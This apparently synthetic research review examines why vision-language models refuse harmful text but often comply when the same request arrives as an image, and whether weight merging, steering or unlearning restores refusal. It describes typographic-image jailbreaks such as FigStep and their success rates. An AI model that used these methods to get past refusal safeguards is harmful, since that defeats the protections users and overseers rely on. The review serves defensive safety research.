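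In Lee and colleagues' setup, the safety tests took about a minute per model, compared with 90 minutes for the visual tests. An experimenter could run the safety tests on all 24 models in under half an hour, then run the visual tests only on those that had regained some refusal.

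## Why can refusal return for text and stay weak for images?

Recent experiments suggest that the chat model's refusal mechanism survives in a VLM and can stop harmful image requests when something triggers it. But images often fail to trigger it, and interpolation doesn't specifically address that failure.

### A chat model with its original weights

At a merge share of λ = 1, a VLM passes its images to the unmodified chat model. MiniGPT-4 (2023) works this way by design, because Zhu, Chen and colleagues trained only its connecting layer. They built it on Vicuna, but Gong and colleagues also tested a version on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B. MiniGPT-4 is a cleaner case than a LLaVA model at λ = 1, because its connecting layer was trained to work with the original weights.

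Gong and colleagues sent this model the 500 FigStep questions, first as typed text and then as typographic images. They asked each question five times, judged the replies by hand and counted the attack as successful if any of the five was harmful.

| Topics | ASR, typed | ASR, typographic image |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| Seven, including illegal activity and hate speech | 5.1% | 76.9% |
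| Three that ask for expert advice | 67.3% | 96.0% |

The second row is the most informative, since LLaMA-2 Chat answered most of the advice questions anyway. On the other seven topics it nearly always refused typed questions, yet it gave harmful answers to about three quarters of the same questions as images. Training had not changed any of its weights, so damage from visual training can't be the cause. (Five attempts make the rates look worse than a single attempt would. With one attempt, FigStep succeeded about 60% of the time.)

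However, the image alone does not explain FigStep's success. A FigStep image contains a heading and an empty numbered list, and the text prompt asks the model to fill in the items. On a subset of 50 questions, Gong and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 18% for the typed question, 30% when they typed out all of FigStep's wording, and 26% when the image contained the plain question and the prompt asked for an answer. Combining the image with the list raised the ASR to 90%. The frozen model therefore kept some resistance to harmful questions in images, although some of its harmless replies may have come from misreading them.

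A merge toward such a model has few image refusals to recover. Restoring the original weights gives no particular reason to expect an intermediate λ to be safer than λ = 1. It could be in principle, because averaged models sometimes outperform both of the models they combine, as Wortsman and colleagues found with image classifiers.

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision is a newer example. According to *Llama Herd Expands*, Meta froze a Llama 3.1 model and trained an image encoder and extra cross-attention layers, which bring image information into the language model. The combined model answers text-only prompts exactly as Llama 3.1 does. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the 11-billion-parameter version on 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, first as typed text and then as text with an image. It refused 76.2% of the typed requests but only 49.3% of the versions with images.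 This gap is much smaller than MiniGPT-4's under FigStep, but it also appeared with the chat model's weights unchanged. Meta also trained the new layers on preference data, which may explain some of the image refusals.

### How often current models refuse

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 472 harmful requests. They paired each request with different images. They also replaced the typed request with a neutral prompt asking for the steps of the activity shown, so only the image could reveal the harm. The table gives refusal rates, so higher is safer.

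| Model | Typed request, no image | Typed request, harmful picture | Neutral prompt, harmful picture | Neutral prompt, request written in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 96.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
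| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.4% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the typed requests whatever image accompanied them, including blank images, noise and ordinary photographs. Refusal rates for typed requests are high partly because Li, Zhang and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the models refused as plain text.

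Simple typographic requests are much less effective against these models than they were against MiniGPT-4. Every model refused written requests more often than harmful pictures under the same neutral prompt. Some of this difference may arise because a picture can leave the user's intention unclear, and an answer about an ambiguous picture may be harmless even though it isn't a refusal.

A harmful request written in an image can make a model refuse an unrelated harmless question. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 1.1% of harmless questions without an image, 8.8% with an ordinary photograph, and 54.5% when the image contained a harmful request.

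### Searching for the neurons behind refusal

Li, Zhang and colleagues looked for individual neurons in the language backbone that produce these refusals. They compared activations at the last input token between harmful requests the model refused and safe requests it answered. This gave about 2,000 candidates per model, and they tested the 500 most promising.

To test a neuron, they replaced its activation with its average over safe requests and measured whether the reply became less likely to begin with a refusal. They kept a neuron only if its effect was clearly distinguishable from those of 300 control neurons. Other neurons can take over when one stops working, so they switched off the neurons they had found and repeated the search twice. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds.

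They ran the search once with typed requests and once with harmful pictures and the neutral prompt. The text search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, 88 on average, while the picture search found between zero and nine. Two models had zero. The result for GLM-4.1V is weak evidence, because that model refused only 5.7% of the pictures and so had almost no refusals to locate. Gemma-4-31B refused over 90% of the pictures, and the search still found no neuron responsible.

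Switching off the text neurons lowered refusal of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points, averaged across all the image conditions, and refusal of harmful pictures by 20 points. Image refusals therefore depend partly on the same neurons as text refusals. Switching off the picture neurons had no consistent effect on refusal of new pictures and sometimes made the model refuse more.

Some of these changes may be in wording, because in certain models, switching off the text neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases and left the decision to refuse in place. The averages above come from GPT-4o's judgments, which allow for differently worded refusals.

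Li, Zhang and colleagues also removed whole directions from the activations, starting with those that best separated harmful from safe inputs. They conclude that text safety lies in about five directions, whereas visual safety needs at least 50. The numbers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B give this contrast only weak support:

| Directions removed | Fall in text refusals | Same, random directions | Fall in picture refusals | Same, random directions |
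|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 points | 1 point | 33 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 6 points | 3 points | 53 points | 25 points |

For text, the effect levels off at only five or six points after five directions, so nearly all text refusals survive. For images, the advantage over random directions grows only from 22 to 28 points. The neuron search is better evidence that visual refusal is spread out. Li, Zhang and colleagues caution that the direction tests don't establish this for every visual safety mechanism.

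### Language-side training can reach images

The results so far might suggest that no change to the language weights could help with images. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, found otherwise. They used unlearning, which here meant training a model away from harmful replies and toward a fixed refusal while keeping its ordinary answers stable. The training changed only adapters in the language model. They applied it to three VLMs that join images and text differently:

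- LLaVA-1.5-7B places the projected image tokens next to the text tokens.
- InstructBLIP-7B first compresses every image into 32 tokens.
- IDEFICS-9B feeds image information into layers throughout the language model.

After training on harmful text alone, all three models had an ASR below 5% on FigStep images. LLaVA's fell from 86% to 1%. But every FigStep item uses the same text prompt, so the models may have learned to refuse that prompt whatever the image contained.

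A second test gives this suspicion some support. On 90 new typographic images in 11 styles, including role play and other languages, the same models failed to refuse between 58% and 69% of the time. LlamaGuard 4 marked only 16% to 39% of the replies as unsafe, but human raters found that it missed about three quarters of the unsafe replies from unlearned models, so the true ASR probably lies between the two ranges. The new requests were also worded differently from the training data, and a typed version of each would have helped separate the effect of the wording from that of the image.

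Transfer in the other direction, from images to text, depended on the model. After training on harmful image-and-text prompts, LLaVA still failed to refuse 40% of 72 typed requests on the same topics, compared with 32% for IDEFICS and 3% for InstructBLIP. Balaji and colleagues attribute LLaVA's result to the loose connection between its image and text tokens, but the three models also differ in their encoders, so this comparison can't prove it. At least in LLaVA, refusal learned from images can stay partly separate from refusal of text.

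### The text mechanism still works

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a VLM's refusal mechanism is missing or inactive when it processes an image. In four VLMs, they computed a refusal direction using only typed requests. They then shifted the activations of 20 harmless image requests along this direction until the model refused, and used the median shift needed as the refusal boundary.

A push of this size made the models refuse 68% to 92% of the 50 harmless image requests given to each. The high rate is partly expected, since a median push should make a model refuse about half of such requests. The controls are more informative, because an equally large push in the opposite direction produced refusals in at most 8% of cases, and one at right angles in at most 18%. A direction learned from text can thus make a VLM refuse while it processes an image. Because the requests were harmless, the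 experiment doesn't test whether the model recognises harm in pictures.

Zhang and colleagues next measured how many harmful requests crossed the boundary without a push.

| Model | Refused, typed | Refused, with image | Past the boundary, typed | Past the boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
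| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

When the models failed to refuse a harmful image request, 92% of their replies on average dealt at least partly with its harmful intent, so misreading the requests doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models to move harmful image requests past the boundary, which raised the average refusal rate to 99% and lowered general ability by less than 2%.

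Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, had already seen a simpler form of this problem in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They typed harmful requests that the model could answer without looking at the accompanying picture. The model gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of them without a picture, 61.5% with one and 56.9% with a blank image. The mere presence of an image was enough to weaken refusal. They corrected the activations by adding back the shift that a blank image causes:

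corrected = original + α · (text only − text with blank image)

This lowered the rate of unsafe replies from 61.5% to 3.2%, and accuracy on ScienceQA fell by about two points. Current models largely no longer have this weakness. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, adding a blank image lowered the refusal rate for typed requests by at most 7.4 points.

The remaining, harder case is when the danger is in the image itself. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report a pilot test in which 98.3% of replies were safe when the harm was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the image. They read 200 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B. The model ignored the dangerous part of the image in 37% of them. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but missed what it implied. For instance, it identified a firearm and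 then gave tips on swapping its components.

They also found that harmful words received 16.2% of the attention paid to text tokens in the layers where refusal forms, while dangerous parts of pictures received 3.0% of the attention paid to image tokens. These shares aren't directly comparable, because a picture usually produces far more tokens than a short question.

Adding a direction derived from harmful text made Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B more likely to refuse dangerous image requests, but in most layers it also made them more likely to refuse harmless ones. At one earlier layer in each model, the effect on dangerous requests was much larger, which could mean that the model already represents some of the danger there. But Xiao and colleagues computed the direction from the same set of dangerous requests, and that overlap may explain part of the selectivity.

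D'Incà and colleagues had found that activations for safe images also tend to point toward refusal. They used their correction to build a steering method that strengthens refusal only when the corrected activation points toward refusal. The method raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on video jailbreaks by 59.4 points and needed no safety data with images or video.

Their finding seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, who reported that harmful images fell short of refusal in their models, but the two teams used different prompts and reference points. Both teams still found that harmful and harmless images lie much closer together along the refusal direction than harmful and harmless texts do.

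### Where image requests get lost

A VLM has to read an image, recognise that the request is harmful and pass this on in a form that triggers refusal. The steering experiments act directly on the last step, so they can produce a refusal even when the model would not reach that step by itself. The neuron search, done without steering, shows that image refusals use some of the text mechanism, but that no small set of neurons reliably detects harm in pictures.

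One possible reason is that image tokens enter the language model in an unfamiliar form. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) attached a small trained projector to GLM-5.2, a frozen text model with 743 billion parameters. At the input, the average image token was almost at right angles to the average text token, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. The similarity rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77, near the end of the network.

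A simple classifier could separate object from background in the projector's output, so the image's content was present much earlier. If refusal depends on layers that respond to text-like activations, a harmful picture's activations may reach those layers before they are similar enough to those of harmful text to trigger refusal. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues didn't test refusal, so this is a hypothesis.

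This would explain why interpolation helps text more. Moving the weights back toward the chat model restores refusal of harmful text requests, but it doesn't teach the model to connect dangerous images with refusal. It also undoes part of the training that taught the backbone to interpret images. The account fits the results for Lingshu, which regained refusal on text but not on typographic images, and the experiment in which freezing layers 6 to 14 protected text refusals more than image refusals.

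A safety vector could still increase refusal for images by making the model more inclined to refuse everything. The model would then refuse many harmful image requests, along with some harmless ones. That would fit the near-perfect FigStep scores of the two medical VLMs, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure the activations that would confirm it.

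## For which pairs of models does merging fail?

Merging fails when the two models did not start from the same weights, and it can fail when they did but their weights have since moved too far apart. Even if the merged VLM works well, merging does not restore refusal if the text model never learned to refuse. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to improve VLMs' reasoning or add languages, so unless noted, the scores in this section measure those abilities rather than refusal.

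### Matching shapes don't prove a shared ancestor

A merge program can only average tensors of the same shape. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 language layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, so the program will normally stop with an error. Separate training is easier to miss than a difference in shape. Meta's first LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B have the same shapes and vocabulary, but Meta trained them separately. A program will average them without an error, but the result will probably be useless because the same unit does different things in each model.

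In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe which weights must correspond when they are transferred from a text model into a VLM. They match the four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices of each layer, with the same orientation and the same order of attention heads. They leave the embedding table, output layer, normalisation weights and biases unchanged. This avoids most vocabulary problems, because averaging the embedding tables of two models that number their tokens differently would mix the vectors of unrelated words. Nobody seems to have published an example of a VLM merge failing this way.

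Merging can work even when neither model descends from the other. LLaMA-2 Chat and Tulu 2 both descend from Llama 2, and Lee and colleagues successfully merged VLMs built on the two. Merging can also fail when one model descends directly from the other. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes merges between a VLM and a version of it fine-tuned to judge generated images. The merged models' visual understanding fell below the weighted average of their parents' scores, and was especially poor when the fine-tuned model had a small share. Wortsman and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in image classifiers.

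### Some published partners have little refusal to give

Several teams have merged LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen VLMs with text models, but they chose partners for language skills and not for safety.

| VLM | Text partner | Study | Chat model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna 1.5 7B | Ratzlaff and colleagues | yes |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | "LLaMA-7B" | Wang, Liu and colleagues | apparently not |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Wang, Liu and colleagues | no, if the name is exact |
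| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wang, Liu and colleagues | yes |
| Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | Wang, Liu and colleagues | yes, if the names are exact |

Qwen changed how it names its models. In Qwen2.5, the plain name means the pretrained model, but in Qwen3 it means the chat model, and the pretrained one has the suffix "Base". The "LLaMA-7B" in the table is probably Llama 2 7B, because *DiM3* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, uses Llama 2 7B as the base for LLaVA-1.5.

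A pretrained partner can make a VLM less safe. Let c be the change from Llama 2 to Vicuna and v the change from Vicuna to LLaVA-1.5. With a merge share of λ, the two possible partners give

merged with Vicuna = Llama 2 + c + (1 − λ) · v

merged with Llama 2 = Llama 2 + (1 − λ) · c + (1 − λ) · v

The second merge reduces the effects of chat training as well as visual training, and Vicuna learned to refuse during chat training. Llama 2 itself adds little refusal to make up for this loss. In the *WildTeaming at Scale* experiments, Llama 2 complied with most harmful requests until its training included safety examples.

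Vicuna refuses text requests, and merging could restore that behavior, although its training might also make it look like a poor partner. Its developers fine-tuned it on conversations that users had shared and gave it no separate safety training like LLaMA-2 Chat's. In Lee and colleagues' text tests, however, it was nearly as safe as LLaMA-2 Chat and far safer than the VLM built on Vicuna. A partner's refusal therefore needs to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the model's name or training history.

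The same concern applies to text models. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that merging specialist models into an aligned one weakens its safety, sometimes severely. Choosing a merge partner for its general ability can therefore make refusal harder to restore. Cohere built Aya Vision on its best-performing text checkpoint. According to *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, this made the VLM more suitable for merging, but a model's performance doesn't show how often it refuses.

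### Four VLMs and their reasoning partners

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, reported that merging could carry reasoning from text models into VLMs without training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, tested the method on four VLMs to see whether it always helps. Each merge is a weighted average of the VLM's backbone and a text model trained for reasoning. The table shows accuracy on three visual math tests before and after merging.

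| VLM and text partner | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-8B + Dart-Uniform | 37.4% → 38.2% | 13.8% → 15.8% | 16.0% → 17.4% |
| Idefics-8B + MetaMath | 51.8% → 53.2% | 17.1% → 11.8% | 11.0% → 12.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B + Qwen2-Math-7B | 61.2% → 60.2% | 21.1% → 21.7% | 26.9% → 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B + DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.9% → 65.8% | 25.0% → 22.7% | 41.4% → 33.2% |

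Huang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that merging helps LLaVA-Next and Idefics but often harms the Qwen models. In their results, only Qwen2.5-VL clearly failed, losing 4.2 points on average over the three tests. Idefics lost 0.8 points, more than the 0.2 that Qwen2-VL lost. Some of the smaller changes could be chance. For example, the MathVision scores all fit a version of the test with 304 questions, on which LLaVA-Next's two-point gain is six more correct answers.

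Merging fails for Qwen2.5-VL regardless of the merge method. On a wider set of reasoning tests, its average score fell from 44.7% to between 40.3% and 42.8% under five methods, including TIES and two versions of DARE.

To explain the difference, Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared the size and direction of each pair's weights layer by layer. The Llama and Mistral pairs were relatively close, while the Qwen pairs were much further apart and differed sharply in the size of their weights. Merging such distant models would be very sensitive to the share each contributes, since even a small share of the partner would move the weights a long way. But distance alone doesn't explain the outcome, because Qwen2-VL was also far from its partner and didn't suffer the same damage. With only four pairs, which also differ in their partners' training, the comparison can't isolate the cause.

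### The same VLM with a different partner

Huang, Ye and colleagues (*FRISM*, 2026) provide a better comparison because they merged one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with two reasoning models. They kept the VLM's own weights and added each reasoning model's task vector at different strengths. The first figure in each pair is the average on six visual reasoning tests, and the second is the average on three perception tests.

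| Strength | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmerged) | 47.4%, 82.9% | 47.4%, 82.9% |
| 0.1 | 46.4%, 82.4% | 47.2%, 82.8% |
| 0.15 | 26.9%, 69.0% | 46.1%, 82.3% |
| 0.2 | 23.8%, 67.5% | 45.3%, 81.5% |

When merged with the DeepSeek model, the VLM worked almost normally at a strength of 0.1 but lost over 40% of its reasoning score at 0.15. A developer who tested only 0.1 would have had little warning. With OpenThinker3, the VLM declined slowly. Randomly chosen coefficients for safety vectors gave similarly erratic results. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B improved from 57.3% to 58.7% when merged with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, so not all Qwen models are unsuitable for merging.

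The reason may lie in how the partners were trained. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already had long additional pretraining on mathematics, whereas OpenThinker3's developers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The DeepSeek model has therefore probably moved further from the weights it once shared with Qwen2.5-VL. Huang, Ye and colleagues also merged it with ThinkLite-VL-7B, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL, and attribute the failure of standard methods on this pair to ThinkLite's extra training. But ThinkLite fell to 28.6% at a strength of 0.15, almost the same as Qwen2.5-VL's 26.9%, so the DeepSeek model is the more likely cause.

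The choice of partner also helps to explain why Wang, Liu and colleagues' merges did the Qwen models little harm. They used ordinary Qwen text models and changed only the attention weights. Ji and colleagues' results support the idea that the partner matters. They trained their own reasoning partners with reinforcement learning from known text checkpoints and gave them a share of only 0.05. Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-NeXT improved on all five visual tests, and Idefics2 on four. On MathVision, Idefics2 gained 0.7 points with this partner, whereas it lost 5.3 with MetaMath in Huang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment. With a larger share of 0.2, Qwen3-VL scored 74.4% on MathVista, slightly below its original 75.0%.

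One of Ji and colleagues' control experiments comes close to the repair itself. They split the gap between a reasoning model and a VLM into two parts:

reasoning model − VLM = (text checkpoint − VLM) + (reasoning model − text checkpoint)

The first part leads back to the text model before reasoning training, and the second is what that training added. Moving Qwen3-VL-8B 5% of the way along the first part alone lowered its scores on four visual tests by 0.3 to 0.7 points. This small move toward a text model did little harm to the VLM, but the experiment doesn't show whether it restores any refusal.

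Merging with a single share can fail when one model has been trained for an entirely different kind of output. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merged a VLM with a robot-control model trained from it. The VLM scored 44.4, 21.7 and 32.5 on three measures of reasoning about physical tasks. The best merge with a uniform share scored 22.2, 15.2 and 22.8, and such merges also lost most of the robot model's ability to handle objects. A method that did not apply one share throughout recovered both abilities much better.

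### Updates from text that VLMs can use

A reasoning vector avoids the problem of distant weights because it changes activations, not weights. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) introduces LIFT, which runs a model on a question and its answer, once with the worked reasoning in between and once without, and records the hidden states of the answer's tokens. The reasoning vector is the average difference between the hidden states from the two runs. LIFT adds this vector to the activations of one layer while the VLM writes its reply.

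The experiments compared vectors from a VLM's text-only base model with vectors from the VLM itself. On six reasoning tests, three of them with images, the base model's vectors raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 66.6% to 68.3%, while the VLM's own raised it to 67.5%. InternVL2.5-8B rose from 67.8% to 69.0% with the base model's vectors and to 68.3% with its own. The gains are small, and on MathVista Qwen2.5-VL's own vector worked better. They still show that Qwen2.5-VL can benefit from vectors computed from a text model, although merging it with a distant reasoning model failed. Chhabra and colleagues found a similar result for refusal in a medical text model, where the original model's refusal direction worked better than the medical model's own.

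*DiM3* tests whether merging weights can transfer multilingual ability from one model to another. Wang, Wang and colleagues merged LLaVA-1.5-7B with Emma-500, a version of Llama 2 7B with further pretraining in many languages. For each column of each weight matrix, they ranked how much the visual and the multilingual training had changed its length and its direction, and gave more weight to the model whose change ranked higher. Each merged column is a weighted average of the two models' columns, with each model's share at least about 27%.

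Despite these large shares, the merged model improved on all six multilingual image tests. On MaXM, which asks for free-form answers about pictures, it rose from 20.1% to 33.4%. It also improved on two of three general visual tests and stayed close on the third. Other methods did much worse with the same pair. PCB-Merging scored 0.06% on MaXM, and several of these methods produced repetitive or irrelevant text. *DiM3* also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on a test in 16 African languages from 38.3% to 45.2%, although three of the languages got worse.

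Both multilingual models used in the merges had gone through extra pretraining, so extra pretraining alone doesn't rule out a merge. Nobody has established how much two models can differ before merging fails, and the limit evidently also depends on the merging method.

These results are encouraging for restoring refusal of text requests, because an update learned from text kept working when an image was present. They are weaker evidence for harmful images, because the questions in the multilingual tests were still written in words, and a harmful picture may contain none. The *DiM3* merge could even reduce refusal in LLaVA, because Emma-500 lacks Vicuna's chat training and merging it in replaces part of that training.

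### Models with no text-only original

Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5, are trained on images and text together from the start. Their developers may never have produced a text-only chat model with matching weights, in which case there is no original model to interpolate toward. An older text model from the same company can substitute only if the new model started from its weights.

The released versions of these models may not need the repair. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, refused nearly all typed harmful requests in Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests. The repair is more likely to be needed when someone fine-tunes such a model for a special purpose and it loses refusals. The fine-tuned model can then be merged with the released, aligned version, as the medical model Lingshu was with Qwen2.5-VL. Because the released version also processes images, every part of one model has a counterpart in the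 other, including the encoder and projector.

*BYOL* (2026) gives some evidence for this approach in text. It describes versions of Gemma 3 that were trained for Chichewa and Māori, then merged with the aligned Gemma 3. The merged models closely matched the aligned model on tests of bias and toxicity, while the unmerged ones did worst. A share of about 0.4 for the aligned model gave the best balance between the new language and English. These tests don't measure refusal, and merging with an aligned VLM doesn't always restore it, since Lingshu did not regain refusal of typographic images.

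### A checklist for a given pair

1. Find out exactly which checkpoint the VLM's developers started from. If there was no text-only original, look for an earlier aligned version of the same VLM. If there is none, use safety training instead.
2. Compare the number of layers, the tensor shapes, the order of attention heads and the token lists. If the vocabularies differ, keep the VLM's embedding and output weights.
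3. Test the partner on harmful requests before merging, with images if it accepts them. If it doesn't refuse clearly more often than the VLM, choose another partner. Also check how many harmless requests it refuses.
4. Measure how far apart the weights are in each layer. No known threshold separates good pairs from bad ones, but a large gap is a reason for caution.
5. Start with a share of about 0.05 and increase it in small steps, testing refusal and visual accuracy at each one. Stop if accuracy drops suddenly, and read some of the replies to see whether the model still answers in a usable form.
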